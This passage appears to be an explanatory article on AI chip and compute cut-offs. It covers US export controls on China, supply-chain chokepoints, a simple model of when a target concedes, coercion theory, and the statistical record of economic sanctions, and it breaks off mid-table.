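# Whether Cutting Off Chips and Computing Power Changes the Behaviour of Non-Compliant Actors

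## Chips, computing power and the ways supply can be cut

A supplier cuts off computing power when it refuses to sell, service or rent AI chips, or the data centres that house them, to a particular state, company or armed force. The target is usually a non-compliant actor, meaning one that has broken or rejected a rule the supplier wants kept. The best-known case is the US export controls on China, which began in October 2022. Governments restricted the supply of computers, nuclear equipment and chemicals used to make drugs in similar ways long before that, and some proposed international agreements on AI would rely on the threat of a cut-off.

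Supporters of cut-offs expect the target to comply, or at least to fall behind, while critics expect smuggling, domestic chip production and retaliation. Both sides can cite cases, and judging between the two views takes some knowledge of what the chips do, who makes them and what the law allows a supplier to withhold.

### What an AI chip does, and how to count chips

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and a chip can calculate each entry of the result without waiting for the others. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the matrix units that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, added in 2017. Each unit could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, which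 takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. The processor also needs data quickly, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside it. The speed of 16-bit operations doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years.

Training a leading model takes many chips. GPT-4 took about 25,000, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If such a run lasts three months, a single chip would need more than six thousand years to do the same work. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, and the rest from better chips and longer runs. The number of chips needed to run a finished model grows in proportion to its users, so even a developer that copies or steals a model needs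 many chips to offer it to millions of people.

Chips differ so much in computing power that analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widespread in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

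By a simple estimate, Huawei's 2025 shipments of the Ascend 910C have the computing power of about 470,000 H100s. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates shipments of about 600,000 and a peak speed of 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second, assuming the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a total processing performance of about 15,800. This measure, used in US law, is trillions of operations a second times the number of bits, so dividing by 8 gives 1,975 trillion operations a second. Using the midpoint of 1,550 for the 910C, one chip has about 0.78 of an H100's computing power, and multiplying by 600,000 gives the total. The fuller model in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, which allows for uncertainty in each input, gives 460,000.

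The unit is based on chips' stated specifications and does not account for memory or software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. It can be misleading for running models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for more than 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). All of these firms except Huawei send their designs to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. High-bandwidth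 memory comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC then joins memory and processor in a single package, a step that requires specialised capacity and is subject to separate shortages.

Huawei has lost access to these firms and builds its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI identifies memory as the main bottleneck, because with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

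More companies are involved further down the supply chain. Dell, Supermicro and others assemble chips into servers and resell them; by one 2023 estimate, cited by You and colleagues, servers that Nvidia packaged itself made up only a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Control is weakest at this stage. Smuggled chips travel inside servers, through third countries and intermediary companies, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes. Ownership is concentrated again at the last step, among the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, though Meta has no rental business.

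How soon a cutoff takes effect also depends on where in the supply chain it happens. Refusing to sell a country lithography machines reduces its chip output years later, while refusing to sell it finished chips affects the next data centre it builds. A company that rents out computing power can remove a customer's capacity at once by ending the contract.

### Chips in hand, chips on order and chips on loan

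A ban on sales affects only the supply of new chips. The target keeps the chips already in its data centres, so immediately after the ban it can do everything it could do before. AI chips last for years, and Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

An actor cut off from new chips holds a shrinking share of the world's computing power as the total grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock keeps growing at that rate, an actor that held a tenth of it when supplies stopped would hold 4 per cent a year later, even if it kept every chip. Roughly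 a tenth of AI compute has ended up in China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, though China's supply has never stopped completely.

This kind of pressure builds slowly, and a target that expects it can buy early. The share of high-bandwidth memory that Epoch AI could not trace to the chips it tracks rose to about 38 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, which is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before new US controls.

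Suppliers can cut off rented computing power after delivery, which exporters cannot do with chips they have sold. Most AI developers depend on rented computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the compute they use. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Early that month, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns. A customer that loses access can look for another supplier, however, so the strength of the threat depends on whether other suppliers would also refuse.

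### The legal tools

Most American cut-offs rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, decides under the Act which goods need permission to leave the country. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, which makes sellers apply before shipping a controlled item to a given destination. The bureau may approve the application, refuse it or delay a decision, and delay itself can restrict supply. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in which 56 per cent had licence reviews that averaged more than 180 days.

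The Entity List applies the licence requirement to named parties rather than to products. According to CSIS, the bureau added about 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over chips that may have gone to China. Listed firms have got round the restriction by trading through affiliates with other names, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The bureau responded with an "affiliates rule" for companies at least half owned by listed ones.

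A denial order is harsher than placement on the Entity List, which leaves room for licences. It bars a named company from any transaction in goods under US export rules and bars others from supplying it, generally as a penalty for a violation. It leaves almost no room for licences, and for a manufacturer that builds with American parts it comes close to a total cut-off.

US export controls reach chips made in Taiwan mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made good under US law if its production involved certain American technology, software or equipment. The US government used the rule to claim authority over ASML's Dutch-made machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

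US export controls long did not cover renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was not subject to its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule of November 2026 ended that exemption for large AI rentals to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

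The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls on China. Nvidia responded to the first thresholds with the A800 and H800, chips that fell just below them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its test of interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data) with one of performance density (processing power per unit of chip area), as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The Biden administration's last expansion was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule but took eighteen months to replace it. In the meantime, Reuters reports, data centres that Chinese companies could rent multiplied in countries such as Singapore. The bureau also suspended its affiliates rule and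 later extended the suspension, as its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) records.

| Date | Change | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter | Reuters |
| October 2023 | Performance-density test brings in the A800 and H800; rules reach more countries | Tighter | Mondaq |
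| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due in May | Tighter | Mondaq |
| April 2025 | Controls extend to the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China | Tighter | Epoch AI |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department declines to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Mondaq |
| Spring 2025 | Letters to suppliers restrict chip-design software | Tighter | CSIS |
| June 2025 | Truce with China: Washington agrees to lift the software curbs and license H20 sales | Looser | CSIS |
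| September 2025 | Affiliates rule takes effect | Tighter | CSIS |
| November 2025 | Bureau suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows H200 sales under licence | Looser | Reuters |
| 9 November 2026 | Bureau extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Still loose | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirements for chips in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese firms, and for shipments to five more countries | Tighter | National Law Review |

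Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent policy changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Because policy changes can make this much difference, a claim about how the controls affected Chinese behaviour means little unless it includes dates.

### Who the target is, and what it can do

The term "non-compliant actors" covers very different cases. A company that broke a law can often end its cut-off by paying a fine and accepting monitors, and its owners want the business to survive. A state that rejects a demand is harder to influence, since its leaders would lose standing as well as money by giving in, and it has the resources to build substitutes and retaliate. A state at war, as Russia has been since 2022, will pay almost any price for chips that go into weapons, and few suppliers expect a shortage of chips to make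 it stop fighting. The last case, still hypothetical for AI, is a state that never joined an agreement to limit AI development. It has broken no promise, and other states would withhold chips to get it to join or to slow its development.

Any of these actors has six possible responses, and most targets combine several:

- comply, by doing what the supplier asks;
- negotiate, by offering part of what the supplier asks, or something else it wants;
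- retaliate, by withholding goods in turn, as China did with rare earths in 2025;
- evade, by getting the chips anyway through smuggling, intermediaries or rental abroad;
- substitute, by finding another source, making a home-grown version or using methods that need less compute;
- seize the resource, or the place that produces it, by force.

Whether a cut-off "worked" depends on its purpose. In coercion, the supplier withholds something to make the target meet a demand, so the evidence is whether the target did what the supplier asked when it otherwise would not have. In denial, the supplier wants the target to be less capable whatever it decides, so the evidence is a quantity, such as H100-equivalents or the months of delay before the target reaches a given level of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is strong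 evidence about capability but not evidence that Beijing has changed any policy.

The 2025 restrictions on chip-design software lasted only a few weeks, too short a time to do much damage to Chinese chip design, and ended in a truce under which China promised to license rare-earth exports. That promise is weak evidence that the restrictions coerced China, because Washington made concessions on the H20 chip in the same deal. Beijing had meanwhile shifted funding to Chinese makers of design software, and CSIS finds that it still treated replacing the American products as urgent after the restrictions ended.

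## When a cut-off should produce compliance, in theory

A supplier that wants to change a target's decision has to tell the target which decision would end the cut-off. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes coercion from brute force on this ground. An army that uses brute force takes what it wants unless its opponent is strong enough to stop it. Coercion works through the opponent's choice, so the opponent must understand the demand and believe that complying will end the harm. Schelling gives the example of jail, where having many criminals behind bars is a success if the purpose is to keep them out of mischief, but a sign of failure if the purpose is to frighten people out of crime.

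Denial only restricts what the target can do. If a control comes with no stated demand and no offer to lift it, the target has nothing to comply with, so its carrying on as before does not mean the control has failed. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (1999) excludes such cases by defining economic coercion as a sender disrupting trade, or threatening to, unless the target accepts "an articulated political demand".

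### Denial and leverage in the US chip controls

The October 2022 controls fit denial better than coercion. According to CSIS, the Biden administration saw export controls as an underused way to slow China's development of advanced AI. The administration publicly justified the controls by listing uses it wanted to prevent, including weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning and human rights abuses. It did not offer to resume sales if China changed its policy. Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold back China's technological rise, so it has little reason to expect that any concession would restore its access to the chips.

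The Trump administration acted on the opposing view in 2025, when it used export controls as leverage in a trade dispute. It restricted chip-design software and also ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security. The theoretical case for this is that a control in force already harms the target and the supplier can offer to lift it, whereas the target may not believe a new threat. Lifting the control can also raise revenue. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that Washington attached a 25 per cent tariff to the H200 chips it agreed to let through.

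The two purposes, coercion and denial, conflict. Schelling argued that coercion can work only when the coercer values the target's pain much less than what the target can do for it. A supplier that regards every advanced chip in China as a danger gains from the cut-off itself, so it will want a very large concession before it sells again, and the target will doubt that it would sell even then. A supplier that trades chips for minerals makes its offer of relief more believable but weakens its claim that the chips are too dangerous to sell. CSIS finds that allies now have cause to question the purpose of the controls and to fear that Washington will reverse course after they have joined. Denial depends on those allies, because Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies control much of the supply chain.

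### A simple model of the decision to concede

When a cut-off comes with a demand, a rational target compares what it would lose under the cut-off with what it would lose by giving in. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. Under the cut-off, the target loses L a year at first, and the loss shrinks at rate s as the target finds substitutes. The target discounts future losses at rate r. If it concedes, it loses C, and the supplier then restores supply with probability p.

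Added up over all future years, the cost of holding out is L/(r + s). A target that concedes pays C, and with probability 1 − p it suffers the cut-off anyway. Conceding is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L/(r + s) > C.

Suppose L = 10, r = 0.05, C = 30 and p = 0.9. If s = 0.05, the yearly loss takes about 14 years to halve. The total loss from holding out is 10/0.10 = 100, and the expected saving from conceding is 0.9 × 100 = 90. This is more than C, so the target concedes. If s = 0.45, the yearly loss starts at the same level but halves in about a year and a half. The total loss is then 10/0.50 = 20 and the expected saving is 18, so the target refuses. With these values of L, r, C and p, the decision changes at s = 0.25, when the yearly loss halves in a little under three years.

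The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country's dependence on a trade relation is determined by how well it could find substitutes if the relation ended, as *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recounts. Yet his own empirical work, and most later work, measured dependence by the volume of trade. Volume can mislead, since a country may import a lot of something it could easily make, or very little of something it could not replace in ten years.

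Evasion lowers L. A target that smuggles in half the chips it has lost, or rents them abroad, suffers perhaps half the loss, or somewhat more if it pays a premium to middlemen. Doubt about the supplier's word lowers p. In the example neither is enough to change the decision alone, but together they are:

| Case (r = 0.05, C = 30) | L | s | p | Expected saving from conceding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
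| Slow substitution | 10 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 90 | Concede |
| Fast substitution | 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 18 | Refuse |
| Evasion halves the loss | 5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 45 | Concede |
| Target doubts the supplier | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | Concede |
| Evasion and doubt together | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 25 | Refuse |

Chatham House says more efficient algorithms also reduce the effect of a chip cut-off, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek. How far they lower L depends on what the target wants. An algorithm that needs half the computing power halves the number of chips the target needs for a model of a given quality. It helps much less if the target wants to keep up with American developers, because a rival with ten times the chips can use it too.

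The model also assumes that the loss is greatest on the first day. This is roughly true of rented computing power, but the loss from a ban on chip sales starts near zero and grows for some years before substitutes begin to reduce it. A government that thinks mainly about the next two years will give such a loss little weight, however large it later becomes.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

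The model represents the demand as a single quantity, C, but compliance also depends heavily on the kind of demand. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent do something, as opposed to deterrence, which is meant to keep it from starting something. Threatening to stop chip sales if a state begins a forbidden project is deterrence, while stopping sales until the state shuts the project down is compellence.

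Deterrence has several advantages over compelling a target to change course. The target complies by doing nothing, so it need not be seen to back down, and every shipment that arrives shows that the supplier is keeping its side of the bargain. To compel, the supplier usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the target moves, so it needs a measure it can bear for that long. It must also set a deadline, or the target can keep delaying, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply. A demand to go back is less clear than a demand to stop, because the target may not know how far to go. The supplier must also be able to reverse the measure after the target complies, or the target has no incentive to do so.

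Some demands, such as not resuming a banned activity, take years to fulfil. Schelling thought that for these the coercer needed a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it could repeat. Exported chips are a poor reward for meeting such demands, because the target can keep them and still go back on its word. If the reward is revocable access, such as rented computing power, the supplier can repeat the threat to cut it off at any time.

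Schelling thought the great merit of cutting off supplies was that it rarely provokes a violent response. A landlord who turns off the water gets rid of a tenant more slowly than one who throws the furniture into the street, but with less risk of a fight. A blockade likewise does little on its first day and leaves the other side to decide how to respond. The slowness is a bigger drawback with chips, because a large state, unlike a tenant without water, can use the time to build its own supply.

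His best example of success is from June 1945, when French forces under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy. France meant to annex the valley, and the French forces announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army withdrew. Every term in the model favoured concession: the French depended entirely on American supplies and could not replace them quickly, the territory was small, Truman asked for one specific act, and de Gaulle had good reason to think that an ally would resume supplies afterwards.

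Richard Nephew, who was the sanctions expert on the American team that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, turned similar ideas into advice for governments in *The Art of Sanctions* (2017). His framework weighs the pain that sanctions cause against the target's resolve to bear it. Before imposing sanctions, the sender must define its objectives and the minimum steps the target must take to end the pain. It must then tell the target what those conditions are, as a review in War on the Rocks stresses. In the terms of the model, pain corresponds to L and resolve mostly to C. But resolve can change under pressure. According to CSIS, the chip controls brought together Chinese organisations that had been less committed to doing without American technology, which suggests that pressure can strengthen resolve instead of weakening it, and can also speed up substitution.

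### Why a target may refuse a deal it would prefer

If a cut-off hurts both sides, there should usually be some bargain that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fail to find such bargains before they fight. His answers apply to economic conflict with little change.

Private information is one reason the two sides may fail to reach a deal that would avoid a cut-off. The target knows better than the supplier how fast it can find substitutes, and it has good reason to exaggerate. The supplier therefore discounts what the target says, even when it is true, and may impose the cut-off partly to learn how fast the target can adapt. A target may also endure a cut-off that it could have bargained away, to show other suppliers that threats do not work.

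The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one will have an incentive to break it later. Fearon's main case is a shift in power. In his model, everything in dispute is worth 1 per period. Suppose that each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, so that holding everything for good is worth 10. Suppose also that a rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight now and a 60 per cent chance from the next period on, and that its declining rival would lose 2 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the rival. From the next period on, fighting would be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so the rising state could then leave its rival as little as 0.2 a period without provoking a fight. Even if the rising state concedes everything in the first period, a deal is therefore worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining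 state, so it fights now.

In general, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of fighting and δ is the weight on the next period. This happens even though neither side misjudges the other. A binding promise by the rising state not to use its future strength would prevent the attack, but nobody can enforce one.

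A concession can cause such a shift by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The refusal led to war. A state that closes its chip programme in return for imports faces a similar risk, because it will depend more on the supplier when the next demand arrives. C then includes the expected losses from later demands, which can push it far above the value of what the supplier is asking for today.

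Fearon notes that the problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would bring a large jump in one side's strength. If the parties can trade in small pieces, neither has to trust the other very far. Chip supply is easy to divide into monthly quotas or short leases, but the target usually has the harder half of the exchange, because closing a chip plant or abandoning a weapons programme is hard to do in stages.

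Drezner builds the same worry into a theory of sanctions. In this theory, states that expect many future disputes care more about their reputation and about who gains relative to whom. Senders are therefore quicker to sanction adversaries, and adversaries are less willing to concede. Drezner predicts significant concessions from allies when the cut-off costs the target far more than the sender. He predicts moderate concessions from adversaries in that case, and minor ones when the costs are closer to equal.

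He opens by contrasting Iraq with Israel. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq lost about half its pre-war national product to UN sanctions and did not withdraw. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building in the occupied territories. The prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused to stop building and lost the next election, and his successor agreed to a freeze in return for the guarantees. The cases illustrate the theory but cannot prove it, because they differ in other ways. Giving up a conquest is a bigger concession than halting new housing. After the Gulf War the United States also wanted Saddam Hussein gone, which left him little hope that compliance would end the sanctions. And the pressure on Israel worked through voters, who could replace their government in a way Iraqis could not.

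### What targets do before the threat arrives

So far we have assumed that the target responds only after the cut-off. It has at least two reasons to act before it, and they lead to opposite behaviour.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) points out that a target that would rather concede than suffer a cut-off should concede when it is threatened. Suppliers therefore mostly impose cut-offs on targets that have already decided to resist. If a supplier threatens 100 targets, 60 concede at once, and 10 of the remaining 40 concede after the cut-off, the true success rate is 70 per cent, but counting only imposed cut-offs gives 25 per cent. Drezner's data on sanctions with economic or regulatory goals support the argument. However, it gives little reason to count the 2022 chip controls as successful coercion, because the US government made no demand that China could have met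 in advance.

A target can also prepare to refuse, and how much it needs to prepare depends on the shape of the trade network. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that globalisation does not spread power widely, because many networks grow unevenly and a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. In Farrell's summary, states with effective jurisdiction over those hubs can use them for strategic advantage. The paper is mainly about finance and information, but chip production is similarly uneven, with ASML and TSMC as hubs.

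Other states can see the hubs too. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model the result as a three-stage game. First, governments tax or subsidise their own firms' use of foreign and domestic inputs. Then a dominant power, the hegemon, demands payments or political concessions from foreign firms and threatens to cut off those that refuse. Finally, the firms produce with the inputs they still have. A firm accepts the demand only if complying leaves it at least as well off as losing access would.

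Suppose a country's banks earn 100 with the hegemon's payment system and 60 with the domestic one. The hegemon can demand up to 40, and if it takes the full amount, the banks are left with 60 whichever system they use. Their government can then help them only by raising the 60. Payment systems become more useful as more banks join, so every bank that uses the foreign system makes the domestic one less useful. In the basic version of the model, each government ends up keeping its banks off the hegemon's system entirely. The hegemon loses its power, and every country is worse off than if there had been no hegemon.

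Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on the hegemon taking the whole surplus. If the hegemon can commit itself to taking only a small share, other countries keep using its system, all of them gain, and the hegemon gains too and keeps its power. By the same logic, the United States may have lost more leverage than it gained from its brief ban on chip-design software in 2025, since Beijing kept funding replacements after the ban ended.

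Clayton and colleagues also find that a dominant supplier's power falls steeply when it loses even a small share of the market. A supplier with 95 per cent of an input is much stronger than one with 85 per cent, because the extra tenth available from rivals can be enough to keep a medium-sized economy going. About a tenth of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, so a rival source of that size could replace everything China has been getting. Huawei's output is still well below that level, at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

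Stockpiling is a quicker form of preparation. In the concession model, with s = 0.2 and the other original numbers unchanged, the expected saving from conceding is 36 and the target gives in. If the target has stored enough chips to postpone the loss by three years, and works on substitutes in the meantime, the saving drops to about 17 and it refuses. A supplier that announces its intentions long in advance gives the target time to concede, as Drezner's argument requires, but also gives it time to stockpile chips.

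### Predictions that the evidence can test

These theories agree on a good deal, and each makes claims that the record of past cut-offs could contradict.

| Prediction | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets comply more often when the supplier names a specific act and can restore supply afterwards | Schelling, Nephew | Equal compliance when the supplier names no terms |
| Concessions come while the target has no substitute, and become rarer as it finds one | Concession model | Targets that concede only after substitutes arrive |
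| Allies concede more than adversaries for the same economic loss | Drezner | Large concessions from rivals under economic pressure alone |
| Targets resist demands that would leave them weaker in the next dispute | Fearon | States that give up their own production in return for a promise of supply |
| Most successful threats end before the supplier carries them out | Drezner | Most concessions come after the cut-off begins |
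| Repeated use of a supplier's power leads targets and bystanders to invest in alternatives | Clayton and colleagues | Buyers that remain as dependent as before |

China's refusal to change its AI policy under the chip controls cannot be used to decide between these explanations. China is a rival of the United States, can afford to build substitutes, and expects further demands, and for most of the period nobody told it what would end the controls. Any one of these might have been enough to cause the refusal. Cases in which only some of them hold are more informative, such as a company that faces a specific legal demand and has no time to replace its suppliers.

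## What statistical studies of sanctions find

Researchers can test some of these predictions against large datasets of economic sanctions. Published success rates range from under 5 per cent to 56 per cent, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a sanction and as a success.

### What counts as a success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known sanctions dataset. It covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, some of them split by target or phase, for a total of 204 observations. The book defines a sanction as a government's deliberate withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations, or a threat to withdraw them.

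The team gave each observation a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and called a product of 9 or more a success, so both scores had to be at least 3. If a sender achieved everything it wanted (4) but sanctions contributed little or nothing (2), the product was 8 and the case counted as a failure. Of the 204 observations, 70 (34 per cent) were successes. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, gives a similar proportion for 224 episodes and calls the team's standards "tolerant".

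The political scientist Robert Pape thought the dataset's standard for success was far too lenient. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that the previous edition had found among 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and nothing else explained the concession better. Five cases met these conditions. He attributed 18 to force, such as a conquest or a coup, found no meaningful concession in 8, classed 6 as commercial disputes and left 3 undecided. The success rate was therefore 4 per cent, or 6 per cent of the 85 cases he considered valid. Because he did not look for missed successes among the failures, his recount could only lower the total. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the dataset's compilers, disputed his conclusions, and he replied in *Why Economic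 Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Researchers disagree about whether sanctions worked in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Britain and the United Nations imposed them in 1965, and white minority rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer's team counted the case as a success because Britain and the United Nations got what they wanted and, in the team's judgement, sanctions had helped. They estimated that sanctions cost Rhodesia 13 per cent of its national product. Pape replied that the government had coped with sanctions for ten years and sought a settlement only after guerrillas gained bases in neighbouring Mozambique and more military aid from the Soviet Union and China.

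Both accounts could be true, since sanctions may have weakened a government that the war then defeated. Nobody can observe how Rhodesia would have fared against the guerrillas without sanctions. Pape's test suits the question of whether a cut-off can change behaviour by itself, while the looser test is suited to cases where a cut-off is combined with other kinds of pressure.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, compiled a newer dataset of 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender only made a threat. They recorded whether the target gave in, but not how much the sanctions contributed. They included trade disputes, which make up 48 per cent of their cases and which the other two studies try to leave out. They do not know the outcome of 388 cases, some of which were still going on, so each definition of success gives two rates.

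| Study | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | Sender at least partly succeeded and sanctions contributed substantially | 34% |
| Pape | Target conceded and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | Target gave in, wholly or partly | 27% of all cases; 38% of those with known outcomes |
| Morgan and colleagues | Target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41%; 56% |
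| Morgan and colleagues | Sender did better than the target, in the coders' judgement | 32%; 44% |

The Global Sanctions Data Base (2025) is larger still, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 in its fourth release, 223 of them new. In *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4*, Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues also provide a version arranged by pairs of countries, which researchers can combine with trade data. The database records the aim officials stated and whether the sanctions succeeded.

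*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review of recent research, uses the database to show that the number of sanctions in force has more than tripled in fifteen years. It also reports that political scientists have come to accept that sanctions do serious economic damage, and economists have come to accept that serious damage often fails to change policy. In 1990 scholars disagreed about whether sanctions would get Iraq out of Kuwait, but in 2022 almost all expected sanctions to hurt Russia's economy without getting its army out of Ukraine.

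### Threats, and targets that nobody has to threaten

The data of Morgan and colleagues give some support to Drezner's argument that the targets most willing to yield do so when sanctions are only threatened. Their data contain 576 successes if negotiated settlements are counted, and 262 of these came before the sender had imposed anything, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss 45 per cent of the successes.

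However, a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions would also miss many failed threats. Of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat, 305 brought no known success, so threats alone worked 46 per cent of the time. Imposed sanctions worked in 314 of 845 cases, or 37 per cent. Leaving out the threats therefore lowers the overall success rate only from 41 to 37 per cent, and the record is still poor when they are included.

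A larger group of successes may be missing from every dataset. Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened to cut off aid to states that trade in uranium-enrichment equipment without safeguards. A government that decides against a weapons programme because of that law never receives a threat of its own. Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave out such standing threats, because counting every law-abiding state as a success would make threats look far too effective. They add a state only once it breaks the rule, so for laws of this kind the data include only states that the threat failed to deter.

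Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that the main effect of American sanctions was to deter states that the United States had not yet sanctioned. If he is right, even a successful policy would have a poor record among sanctioned states, because the governments with most to lose would never start a nuclear weapons programme. India, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite the threat of American sanctions, counts as a failure in the data. The difficulty is that a state can have many other reasons not to build a bomb, including the cost, treaty commitments and the protection of an ally.

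Hufbauer and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside the nuclear field. A 2007 study by Petrescu found that sanctions against states in military conflicts modestly reduced the chance that the target, or other states in a similar position, would start a different conflict in the next five years.

### Which targets give in

Statistical results about why sanctions succeed often depend on which other factors the researcher includes. To address this, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, took 18 factors proposed in earlier studies and ran 262,143 regressions, one for each possible combination, on an earlier version of the data on threats and sanctions. They then checked whether each factor's effect kept the same direction and stayed statistically significant across the models.

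Only two factors, severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution, passed both tests for threats and for imposed sanctions. The table shows some of their other results alongside the simpler comparisons by Hufbauer's team.

| Comparison | Success rates in Hufbauer and colleagues | Result in Bapat and colleagues, threats and sanctions together |
|---|---|---|
| Modest demands against all others | 51% and 30% | Success less likely on major political and security issues, but not in every model |
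| Friendly against hostile relations beforehand | 46% and 19% | No consistent effect of alliance or rivalry |
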